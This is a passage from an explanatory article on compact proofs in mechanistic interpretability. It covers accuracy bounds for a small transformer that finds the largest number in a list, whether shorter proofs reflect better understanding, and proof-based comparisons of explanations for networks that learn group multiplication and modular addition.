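| | f when x = 1 | f when x = 2 | g when z = 1 | g when z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The true minimum is 10 for either value of y. If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 for each, so our lower bound on the total is 0. This bound is valid but poor, because f reaches its minimum when y is 2 and g when y is 1.

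The trick is to notice that f depends mainly on y and hardly at all on x. We average f over x, which gives 10.5 when y is 1 and 0.5 when y is 2, and we add these averages to g before minimising. The smallest total is then 10.5. What remains of f is its difference from the average, which is never below −0.5. Adding the two minimums gives 10, the exact answer. In symbols, with f̄(y) for the average of f over x,

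min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

This inequality holds for any f and g, so the trick can't make a proof unsound. It helps only if f varies little with x. Otherwise, it can make the bound worse. In the network, f could be the direct path's contribution, with x as the last number and y as the answer. The direct path favours large answers about equally for every last number, so its average over last numbers approximates it well.

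The best subcubic strategy proves an accuracy of 70.2% with the trick, compared with 34.9% without it. Both proofs take about 2²¹ operations.

### Replacing tables with rank-one approximations

The proofs described so far require multiplying out the full QK, OV and direct tables, which takes about v²d multiplications per table, where v is the number of possible tokens and d is the length of the vectors. Because the QK table is close to rank one, C can avoid computing it in full. C can compute the rank-one part from its factors with little computation, and then only needs to bound the error from leaving out the rest.

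Softmax gives the same proportions if we add the same amount to every score, so an error can affect attention only if it is larger for one number than for another. C therefore needs an upper limit on the difference between any two entries in the same row of the leftover table. The table is a product of matrices, and multiplying them out would take as long as before.

The "max row-diff" trick limits these differences without the multiplication. For two matrices A and B, it uses the inequality

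largest difference within a row of AB ≤ largest value, over rows r of A, of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest difference within row k of B)

C finds the largest difference within each row of B once and reuses it for every row of A. If A is 64×32 and B is 32×64, this takes about 4,000 steps instead of 131,000.

However, the trick ignores cancellation. Let A be the single row (1, −1), and let B have the rows (3, 1) and (2, 0). The product AB is (1, 1), so the difference within its row is zero. The trick gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 because it assumes that the two contributions reinforce each other, when they cancel.

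The trick works well when used moderately. Gross and colleagues removed the largest rank-one parts from each matrix in the QK circuit, multiplied out some of what was left, and applied the trick to the resulting pair. This limited the error within a row to about 5.7. The network divides its scores by √32, or about 5.7, before applying softmax, so the limit corresponds to an error of about 1 in the final scores. A one-unit change in the size of a number shifts the score by 1.22. In the worst case, the approximation could make neighbouring numbers hard to distinguish, but not numbers several units apart. The accuracy bound falls only a few points, to 66.1%.

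If C applies the trick repeatedly, so that it never multiplies the leftover matrices together, its work on the QK circuit is proportional to the number of weights in the circuit. But the possible errors compound from one matrix to the next, and the bound falls to 31.6%.

For comparison, the team tried a cruder way to limit the error, using only the largest singular value of the leftover table. On lists of five numbers, this lowers the bound with a rank-one QK circuit from 68.2% to 33.5%. It is useless for the direct path, where the bound is 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, or about 50 of the billion possible lists.

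### The results side by side

The 100 subcubic strategies combine five ways of handling the direct path with ten ways of handling the error in the QK circuit, each with or without the mean+diff trick. The table gives the average bound over the 151 networks for the main types of strategy. In the table, v is the number of possible tokens, k is the length of the list and d is the length of the vectors. The later rows all use the mean+diff trick.

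| Proof | Growth in computation | Bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Best subcubic | v²k² + v²d | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 66.1% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 63.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
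| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 60.1% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | v²k² + vd + v²d | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

"Quadratic" refers to the strategies that apply the row-diff trick repeatedly to the QK circuit. The bounds above are from later versions of the paper, which Gross and colleagues revised many times between June and December 2024. In June they reported bounds of 98.5% for the cubic proof and 83.2% for the best subcubic proof.

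The last column is the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if we accept the structure that the proof assumes. The brute-force proof assumes no structure. It treats the network as an arbitrary function that gives 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, so it needs 64⁵, or 2³⁰, parameters. The cubic proof assumes the division into paths, so it needs only the 12,800 (about 2¹⁴) entries of the five tables. A subcubic proof replaces some of the tables with simpler descriptions.

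Moving from brute force to the cubic proof is by far the best tradeoff in the table, removing nearly all of the computation while lowering the bound by less than five percentage points. Going from cubic to subcubic reduces computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The low-rank and quadratic strategies save so little at this scale that their operation counts round to the same power of two, although the bound falls as low as 28.3%. Their advantage is that the work on particular parts of the network grows more slowly, which would matter more with a large vocabulary and long vectors.

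### Longer lists

A saving in computation is more useful when brute force is impossible. Adding one number to the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64, but it makes the cubic proof only slightly longer. The team tested this by running the same proof strategies on the 604 other networks, with 151 networks in each setting:

| Length of list | Possible numbers | Brute-force operations (estimated) | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Best subcubic bound |
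|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 63 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 0 to 63 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 0 to 127 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 0 to 63 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. It guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% over about 10³⁶ possible lists, and the longer lists required no new argument.

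These networks are still more than 99% accurate according to sampling, so the bounds become looser as the lists get longer. A likely reason is that longer lists more often contain a number just below the largest. Those are the lists the cubic proof is most likely to count as wrong, and the subcubic proofs exclude many of them in advance.

### The part that resisted compression

In the first results table, every row after the cubic proof includes the term v²d. The low-rank strategies remove this term from the QK circuit and the direct path, but not from the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues found no way to usefully bound that circuit without multiplying out its whole table.

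A single pattern explains all but a small error in the QK table. The OV circuit is harder because it copies, and a table for copying has no dominant pattern, since each of its 64 rows must have its largest entry in a different column. The most obvious such table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its 64 singular values are all equal. The network can't produce that table exactly, because its vectors have length 32, which limits the OV table to 32 nonzero singular values.

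A network can still copy with fewer dimensions than there are tokens. For example, 64 points around a circle could serve as both the input and output vectors. Each token's score would then be highest for itself, using only two dimensions. If the team had known that the networks used a regular arrangement like this, a short argument about it might have covered all 64 rows. The trained networks do copy in 32 dimensions, but the team could not explain how, so C has to compare the entries one by one. The team thought a faster proof would probably need a more sophisticated geometric check of how the output vectors are arranged.

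## Whether a shorter proof shows better understanding

Gross and colleagues could not explain the transformer's OV circuit, and they also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with it. They generalize from this, proposing that a proof's length and the tightness of its bound together measure how well the proof explains the network.

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of measuring explanations, partly because the proofs were so hard to get. On their slides for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Gross and colleagues wrote, "Proof length can be a metric on mech interp".

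Such a metric would be useful for automated interpretability. OpenAI used one GPT model to label the neurons of another, and Gross finds it hard to say how much to trust the labels. If an automated system had to produce a proof instead, a plausible but false explanation would score badly because it would give a poor bound.

### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. A proof that is much shorter than brute force, but gives nearly the same bound, must use some structure in the network.
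2. The structure it uses is an explanation of why the network performs well.
3. Of two proofs with equally tight bounds, the shorter one therefore contains the better explanation.

A brute-force proof checks every input separately. A shorter proof of an equally good bound has to settle many inputs at once, which works only if the network treats those inputs alike in some respect that matters for the answer. Gross expects to find such regularities in any network that generalises, since a network can only handle unfamiliar inputs by treating them like familiar ones. The bound has to be equally good because checking only half of the inputs also halves the length of the proof without using any structure, but lowers the bound by about half.

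Even with that condition, the structure may have nothing to do with what the network has learned. Suppose we keep the brute-force proof but look up each list's logits in the five precomputed tables for the three paths. This takes several hundred operations per list, instead of more than ten thousand to multiply everything out. The proof becomes at least ten times shorter and its bound is still exact. But we can compute such tables for any network with this architecture, including an untrained one, so we learn nothing from the shorter proof about how this one finds the largest number.

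The step from structure to explanation depends on the view that understanding is compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this account, we understand a set of observations if we have something shorter from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. A record of a pendulum's positions might fill many pages, but the equation of motion and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. A list of random numbers has no shorter description, so there is nothing in it to understand.

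Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a compression as an explanation only if it helps somebody understand. A zip file is a compressed version of a document, but having it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the document. Similarly, the length of a proof can show that it exploits some regularity, but not whether a person could learn anything from that regularity.

If the structure is an explanation, it is fairly natural to conclude that a shorter proof shows better understanding. Two proofs that reach the same bound account for the same amount of the network's success, and the longer one probably treats some inputs separately that the shorter one handles together. Gross goes further and calls finding reasonably sized proofs "understanding-complete", a phrase modelled on a computer science term. It implies that anyone who could find such proofs in general could also understand networks.

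### Why length and tightness go together

Neither length nor tightness means much by itself. The empty proof is the shortest possible and the brute-force proof is the tightest, but neither contains any insight, so we have to compare proofs on both measures at once. One proof is clearly better than another if it is shorter or tighter and no worse in the other respect. The proofs that no other known proof beats in this sense form a frontier, and a new explanation is an advance if it leads to a proof beyond that frontier.

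Some proofs are easy to compare. The mean+diff trick, for example, doubles the best subcubic bound for about the same computation, so the proof that uses it is clearly better. That proof also reflects a fact about the direct path that the other proof doesn't use.

The cubic proof and the best subcubic proof are harder to rank. The subcubic one is about 16 times shorter, but its accuracy bound is 25 percentage points lower. Both are on the frontier, and we have no principle for deciding how many points of accuracy a factor of 16 in length is worth. So we can use the measure to rank two explanations only when one proof is better on length or bound and no worse on the other.

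The frontier also depends on the proof writer's ingenuity. If someone found a cleverer way to bound the OV circuit, the same interpretation of the network would score better.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To test whether shorter proofs show more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding other than proof length. They chose unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters that remain once we accept the structure a proof assumes.

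A proof analyzes some parts of the computation and treats others as black boxes. It assumes nothing about a black box except how many inputs are possible and how many numbers the box returns. A box with n possible inputs and m output numbers needs n × m values to specify it, because each output could be any number for each input. For example, a box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers needs 128 values. The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the total number of these values across all its black boxes.

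Gross and colleagues define the dimension of a box more formally as the logarithm of the number of functions it could be. If a computer can store B different values for each number, there are B¹²⁸ possible functions from 64 tokens to two numbers, and the base-B logarithm of that number is 128.

For the brute-force proof, the whole network is a single black box, which is why its total is 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion (2³⁰).

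The cubic proof grants the division into paths and the way softmax combines them. The black boxes are the five tables:

| Table | Size | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QK, by token | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| QK, by position | 64 × 4 | 256 |
| OV, by token | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| OV, by position | 4 × 64 | 256 |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 12,800 |

This rounds to 2¹⁴. Subcubic proofs bring the total down further. A rank-one QK table, for instance, counts for 128 dimensions instead of 4,096.

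The cubic proof leaves 12,800 numbers unexplained, although the network has only about 8,300 weights, which describe it completely to anyone who knows the architecture. But Gross stressed to Filan that the goal is to compress the proof, which is a record of the network's computation on every input, rather than the network. A description can be larger than the network and still lead to a shorter proof. A crosscoder, for example, typically has many more features than the network has internal dimensions, but only a few are active on any one input, so there may be less to compute.

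### Do shorter proofs leave less unexplained?

Gross and colleagues plotted the 102 strategies and found that shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which they call a "suggestive correlation."

But 100 of the 102 strategies are subcubic, and the rounded figures for their main types differ by only about a factor of two in length and in dimensions. Brute force and the cubic proof lie far outside that range. If we scattered 100 subcubic strategies at random in a region a factor of two wide in both length and dimensions, then added brute force and the cubic proof, the correlation between the logarithms would still be about 0.98. A strong overall correlation is therefore compatible with no relation among the subcubic proofs.

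The rounded figures for the subcubic proofs are not encouraging either. Simplifying only the QK table leaves about 2¹² unexplained dimensions, while simplifying the direct path as well leaves about 2¹³. We would expect the second strategy to leave fewer, because it assumes more structure.

The experiments with longer lists mostly repeat the pattern. For lists of twenty numbers, brute force leaves 2¹²⁶ dimensions unexplained. The cubic proof still leaves about 2¹⁴, because longer lists enlarge only the two small position tables, but it takes about 16 times as many operations as it does for lists of four.

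The two distant points are also problematic. Both axes partly measure the same thing, since a proof has to read every value in its black boxes, and one with a billion free parameters can't be short. The fall from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴ comes entirely from the division into paths, which holds for every network of this architecture. The exhaustive proof that looks up its answers in the five tables would have the same 12,800 unexplained dimensions as the cubic proof, but it would be a few hundred times longer and its bound would be exact. So counting unexplained dimensions doesn't capture whatever lets the cubic proof avoid going through every list.

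So the correlation fits the claim that compact proofs require understanding, but it is weak evidence for it. Gross and colleagues devised the measure for this purpose, and the people who designed the strategies already knew the interpretation. A better test would need many proofs of intermediate length, preferably found by a person or program that wasn't trying to use a particular interpretation.

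### Tighter bounds from more faithful interpretations

A second experiment holds proof length constant. The QK table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 networks than in others. The ratio of its first singular value to its second averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130. When a proof replaces the table with its rank-one part, a higher ratio makes the replacement more faithful to the weights.

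This is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, because the singular values describe an intermediate step. Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match those inside the network, whereas behavioural faithfulness only requires the explanation to predict the right outputs.

Gross and colleagues took several subcubic strategies that use the rank-one part and plotted each network's tightness against its ratio. A given strategy does essentially the same computation on every network, so the length hardly varies. Tightness rose with the ratio, and the trend was clearest for the strategy that limits the error using a singular value:

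tightness ≈ 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44, with R² = 0.41

R² is the share of the variation in tightness that the line accounts for, so the remaining 59% is due to other differences between the networks. The effect is also modest, since an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (130) goes with a rise of about 2.6 percentage points in tightness. On the other networks, with longer lists, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 and the slopes were smaller.

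For this strategy, the relation comes from the limit that the program C needs on how much the leftover part of the QK table could change the difference between two attention scores. The strategy uses √2 times the largest singular value of the leftover part, which is essentially the second singular value of the full table. The network then divides its scores by √32, so the limit becomes a quarter of that singular value.

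If the second singular value is 10, C must allow for an error of 2.5. The score rises by about 1.24 for each unit in the size of a number, so this is like misjudging a number by two units. If the second singular value is 16, the allowance is 4, or more than three units. C then covers fewer of the lists in which the runner-up is close to the largest number, so the bound falls.

The bound is calculated partly from a measure of faithfulness, so we would expect the two to be related. The result confirms that the method works as intended. The other strategies limit the error in different ways, so their trends are more informative about whether tighter bounds go with greater faithfulness in general, but those trends are less clear.

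The result also seems to conflict with the main table of bounds, in which the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Among proofs of the same type, a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound. But a shorter type of proof discards more detail, which loosens the bound unless that detail was completely irrelevant. "More understanding" can therefore mean either that a proof uses more of an interpretation, which makes the proof shorter, or that the interpretation is more accurate, which makes the bound tighter.

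### What the proofs taught their authors

If compact proofs contain explanations, we might hope to learn something from them. In one example from Gross and colleagues, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changes the bound, which implies that the direct path barely depends on the last number. They also suggest running all the strategies on a network to see which gives the best bound. If factoring out an average improves the bound even after the largest rank-one parts are removed, the matrices still have some structure in common.

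These are real facts about the networks, but small ones. The team had worked out the main algorithm with standard interpretability methods before writing the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". So the experiment shows that understanding the networks helped people write shorter proofs with useful bounds, but it leaves open whether someone who started with a short proof would gain a comparable understanding.

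### Short proofs that explain little

Even a short proof could teach a reader almost nothing, partly because the method doesn't count the effort of finding a proof towards its length. A proof can therefore include the result of a huge search. The subcubic proofs already do this on a small scale. Their table of gaps, which specifies how far below the largest number the others must be, can have thousands of entries. C can check each entry quickly, but the table doesn't show why a gap is 2 in one place and 4 in another.

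The crosscoder method could take this much further. The proof would list the active features for every piece of text in the dataset, and a computer could check the proof even if nobody knew what any of the features meant.

Some of the mathematics is also about matrices in general. Filan, who had supervised one of the later projects, remarked that much of the work seemed to be tedious manipulation of error terms. Gross partly agreed. He said that a proof explains both how an idealised algorithm gets the right answer and how this particular network follows that algorithm closely enough. He called the second part "fiddly" and "somewhat lacking insight", but the methods the team developed for the task of finding the largest number turned out to be exactly the ones they needed for two other tasks. Improving those methods would therefore shorten many proofs without teaching anyone anything new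 about the networks.

The cubic proof shows a milder version of the problem. It has by far the best combination of length and tightness, but it doesn't use the fact that attention rises with the size of a number, which most people would consider the main part of the explanation. So a proof can score well while omitting the most interesting part of the mechanism.

### Good explanations without short proofs

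The opposite case, a good explanation with no known short proof, may be more common. Gross gave Filan an example from geometry. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all pairs of randomly chosen vectors are almost at right angles. This is a good explanation of why a network that stores its features as random-looking directions can keep them apart. But the obvious way to prove it for a particular set of 10,000 vectors is to check all 50 million pairs, and Gross says that doing much better would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

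One could reply that the explanation is incomplete, because "they are random" explains why a typical set of vectors has the property but not why this particular set does. Gross and colleagues take roughly this position when they claim that "the challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". On this view, a poor bound indicates a gap in what we know.

However, they speculate that there is often no short, human-understandable reason why small errors in a network don't accumulate. If that is right, a researcher could know everything worth knowing about a network and still have no compact proof. The length of the shortest proof would then partly measure how much patternless detail the network contains, which insight could not reduce. Whether we call this a failure of understanding depends on whether we think an absence of pattern needs an explanation.

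### Accuracy, simplicity and other virtues

Philosophers of science have long asked which of two theories we should prefer when both fit the evidence. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their answers to interpretability. They collect a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The most relevant here are:

- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data we have observed.
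- Simplicity can mean the number of things the explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- Fruitfulness is success in predicting data that weren't available when somebody devised the explanation.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance of accuracy against complexity. The Greek myth of the seasons is easy to vary, because we could swap one god for another and predict the same weather. The tilt of the Earth's axis is not.

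Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the tightness of a compact proof as accuracy and its compactness as simplicity, so a good explanation improves on the best existing trade-off between the two. They rate compact proofs favourably against three other ways of explaining networks, partly because the method directly optimises for both accuracy and simplicity.

The framework gives a reason to care about proof length. The brute-force proof, called the "straightforward explanation" in the framework, is perfectly accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable. It fails because it treats every input independently, is extremely complex, and predicts nothing new. The framework's cautionary example of neglecting simplicity is conspiracy theories, which can account for every odd fact, but only with an enormous amount of special pleading.

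Neither half of the translation is exact, though. In this framework, accuracy measures how well an explanation predicts what we observe, while tightness depends on the worst that could happen in the parts the explanation leaves out. The rank-one account of the QK circuit is an excellent predictor, but the proofs based on it that take the least computation guarantee a model accuracy of only about 30%.

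Simplicity fits even less well. The length of a compact proof is the time it takes to check, which is not one of the three kinds of simplicity they list. Brute force is very simple if we measure the length of its description, which is one sentence, "run the network on every list and count the right answers", followed by 8,300 weights. Adding a table of gaps makes a proof longer to write down but quicker to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability still lacks a proper definition of simplicity, so we can't yet use their framework to show that checking time is the right measure.

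Their ratings also come from their own rubric. Jaburi is not a neutral judge, having co-written the work on group operations and contributed the text of one of the proofs about the largest number.

The evidence is most mixed on fruitfulness, which they place among the three most important virtues. The proofs gave no new insight into the mechanism. But the team worked out their interpretation by studying a single network, and it held for the other 150. The proof strategies the team built on it then gave useful bounds for 604 more networks, on lists up to five times as long.

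## Using proofs to judge between rival explanations

In 2023, two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task, reverse engineered it, and reached apparently incompatible conclusions about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this disagreement to illustrate why interpretability needs a principled way to choose between explanations. Wu and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with compact proofs.

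### A network that combines shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same result as a single shuffle, every shuffle can be undone, and one of the 120 leaves all the cards where they are. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a group, and the group of all shuffles, or permutations, of five objects is S₅. Order matters, so we write xy for doing y first and then x.

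The network receives x and y and has to pick xy from the 120 possible answers. There are 14,400 pairs of inputs, and Wu and colleagues trained on a random sample 40% as large as the full set. The network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. For each unit i, the weights amount to three lists of 120 numbers: lᵢ for the first input, rᵢ for the second and uᵢ for the answer. The logit for a possible answer z is

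logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

A unit can only add two numbers, replace a negative sum with zero, and scale the result, so it isn't obvious how 128 of them could combine shuffles.

### Representations and cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. A representation, ρ, assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. For example, a shuffle of five cards can be represented by a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. The trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the number of cards that stay in place. It is 5 if nothing moves and at most 3 otherwise.

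According to this explanation, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹. The score is highest when undoing z exactly reverses xy, which happens only if z is the right answer. The networks use irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller ones. The most important is the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which is the 5×5 one with a redundant direction removed. Another is the sign, which is 1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number.

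In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. But the team didn't explain how ReLU units multiply matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a pattern in individual units. In one of their examples, the five places in the row of cards have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. l(x) is the value of the place whose card x moves to place 1, and r(y) is minus the value of the place to which y moves the card from place 5. If the two places are the same, l(x) and r(y) cancel, and the combined shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 1. If y moves that card to place 4 but x moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The unit is then active,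 which rules out every answer that moves the card from place 5 to place 1.

If the places are swapped, the sum is −4 and ReLU replaces it with zero. A second unit with reversed signs can cover that case. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting and final place are ruled out is enough to identify the answer.

The 24 shuffles that move the card in a given place to place 1 form a coset, so l(x) depends only on x's coset. Stander and colleagues found this pattern in almost every unit, sometimes with other kinds of cosets, and concluded that the network uses cosets rather than matrix multiplication.

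### An explanation that combines the two

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described the individual units correctly but had missed how they fit together. In the four-dimensional space of the standard representation there are five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices permute, just as the shuffles permute the cards. Wu and colleagues call a set like this a ρ-set. A circuit has one unit for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and all of its units share another vector, a. Up to scaling, the circuit computes

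f(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] · max(0, b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. For the standard representation, this gives 25 units. The place values in the coset example are the dot products of a with the five vectors, so the unit from that example is one of the 25.

We can work out what the whole circuit does by writing v(m) for the value of place m. The sum simplifies to

f(z) = constant − Σₘ max(0, v(w(m)) − v(m)), where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

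Here w is the shuffle that undoes y, does z and then undoes x, and w(m) is the place to which it moves the card in place m. If z is the right answer, xy, the shuffles cancel, so w leaves every card in place and the penalty is zero. For any other z, w moves at least two cards, including at least one to a place with a higher value, so there is a penalty.

With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the constant is 8, so the right answer scores 8. A wrong answer for which w swaps the first two places scores 6, and no other wrong answer scores higher. The right answer's lead of 2 is the same for every x and y because the scores depend only on w. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. A short proof needs this regularity because it allows one calculation to cover all 14,400 pairs.

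The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 units, while the other's smallest set has ten and needs 100. Across all the representations of S₅, the order in which networks favour them matches the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the size of the matrices.

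### The verifier and its bounds

Wu and colleagues test the explanation by labeling each unit with its representation and vectors and passing these labels to a verifier. An automated procedure extracts the labels from the weights. One of its steps is fragile, so they run the procedure several times on each network and keep the labels that give the highest bound. This selection is valid because the verifier is sound, meaning that no labels can raise its bound above the true accuracy.

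The verifier uses an idealised network built from these labels. It first checks that the representation permutes each set of vectors and that the units in a circuit share the same a. Because of bi-equivariance, running the idealised network on a single pair then gives its margin on all 14,400. The verifier counts the pairs on which this margin exceeds the allowance for the idealised network's distance from the real one.

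The verifier bounds the distance by treating the weight errors and the activations as vectors and multiplying their lengths, which can't underestimate the error in a logit. Comparing all 120 logits on every pair would take as long as brute force. Suppose two units have errors of 0.3 and −0.4 in their output weights and activations of 4 and 3. The real effect is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, but the vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5, so the verifier allows for an error of 2.5. This method is crude, but it removes a factor of 120 from the growth in computation. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This saving is much smaller than a factor of 120, probably because overheads matter at this size.

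Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, with an average true accuracy of essentially 100%. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. A verifier based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its idealised networks scored the right answers highest, but the allowance for their distance from the real networks was far larger than the margins by which they did so. Wu and colleagues also report getting no useful bound from the representation explanation alone.

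### The networks that did not fit

Most of the other bounds were close to zero. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with these bounds and found that many departed from the ρ-set explanation in one of two ways. In some, the vector a varied between units, as if different units assigned different values to the same place. The scores then depend on more than w, so one calculation no longer covers every pair. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit, so the penalties in the formula were incomplete.

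Altogether, 45 networks had at least one of these defects. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for essentially all of the overall average of 50.4%. Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand the defective networks by trying and failing to prove anything about them. They still don't know how those networks get nearly every answer right.

The explanation holds less often for other groups. It failed for 48% of networks trained on shuffles of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on the 60 even shuffles of five. Widening the networks trained on shuffles of five didn't help much. Missing pairs seem more common when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group, perhaps because a complete circuit then needs more units. The team obtained useful bounds for some networks on both groups, but had only preliminary results for groups whose representations require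 complex numbers.

The choice of score matters too. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting the proof to bound the loss, which also reflects the network's confidence, but neither gave a meaningful result.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to fill a gap in a well-known explanation. Their networks add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 = 11. Each network is a one-layer transformer that always divides its attention in the same way and has an MLP with 512 ReLU units.

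Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle. For inputs a and b, the MLP receives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2, where k is one of a few frequencies, and returns a point at twice that angle. But the researchers knew this only from running the MLP on every input, so their explanation treated the MLP as a black box.

Yip and colleagues found that each unit works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase, φ, a fixed shift in the angle. Its activation is proportional to max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), apart from a factor that depends on a − b, and its weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve from many narrow rectangles, one per unit. The exact area is

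∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The result is largest when c is the right answer.

This interpretation lets the team bound the MLP's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. They split ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value. The absolute value's curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a unit samples it, its height differs from the sampled height by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum errors takes one pass over the units. The total bounds the error for every a, b and c, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

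In the main network, the real error was between 3% and 5% of the typical size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The proven bounds were between 48% and 70%, which is 11 to 16 times the real error. Yip and colleagues call these bounds non-vacuous because they are below 100%, the error from replacing the integral with zero. The bounds limit the error in the MLP's output but don't guarantee any particular accuracy for the network.

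The bounds are loose partly because the method ignores cancellation. If the rectangles are too crowded in one region and too sparse in the next, the two errors partly offset each other, but the team knew no efficient way to account for this.

Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all of their units. In those 100, the team examined 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the real error was below 10% in 82% of them. For this group, the median bound on the integration error was 47% of the trivial bound.

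By opening the black box, Yip and colleagues also discovered that most units respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This second response favours the right answer when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero, which is exactly when the angle-doubling algorithm should have trouble because the scores for all the answers are nearly equal. By contrast, the proofs about finding the largest number produced no comparable insight. Wu and colleagues suspect that their networks with missing pairs also approximate a sum by numerical integration, but haven't shown this.

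### How much a failed bound counts against an explanation

The coset explanation could be largely right despite its 0% bounds. In the modular addition results, an explanation that was accurate to within 5% gave error bounds more than ten times too large, and turning the coset explanation into a proof may involve a similar loss.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their coset verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. For each group of units that rules out the same answers, the verifier counts only the weakest signal that any relevant pair of inputs produces. The coset explanation also leaves out the biases, which are large in the trained networks. They tried to compensate by training networks without biases, but the bounds were still vacuous. They wrote the verifiers for their own explanation and its rival, and someone more sympathetic to the coset explanation might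 have found a better verifier for it.

A stronger reason to think the coset explanation is incomplete is that it doesn't specify which values the units assign to the places or whether different units use the same ones. The short proof depends on these details, and a verifier that added them to the coset explanation would essentially be using ρ-sets. All 100 networks matched both of the earlier descriptions, including the 45 that didn't fit the new one. So the earlier explanations apply to more networks, but they explain less about how each network gets its answers.

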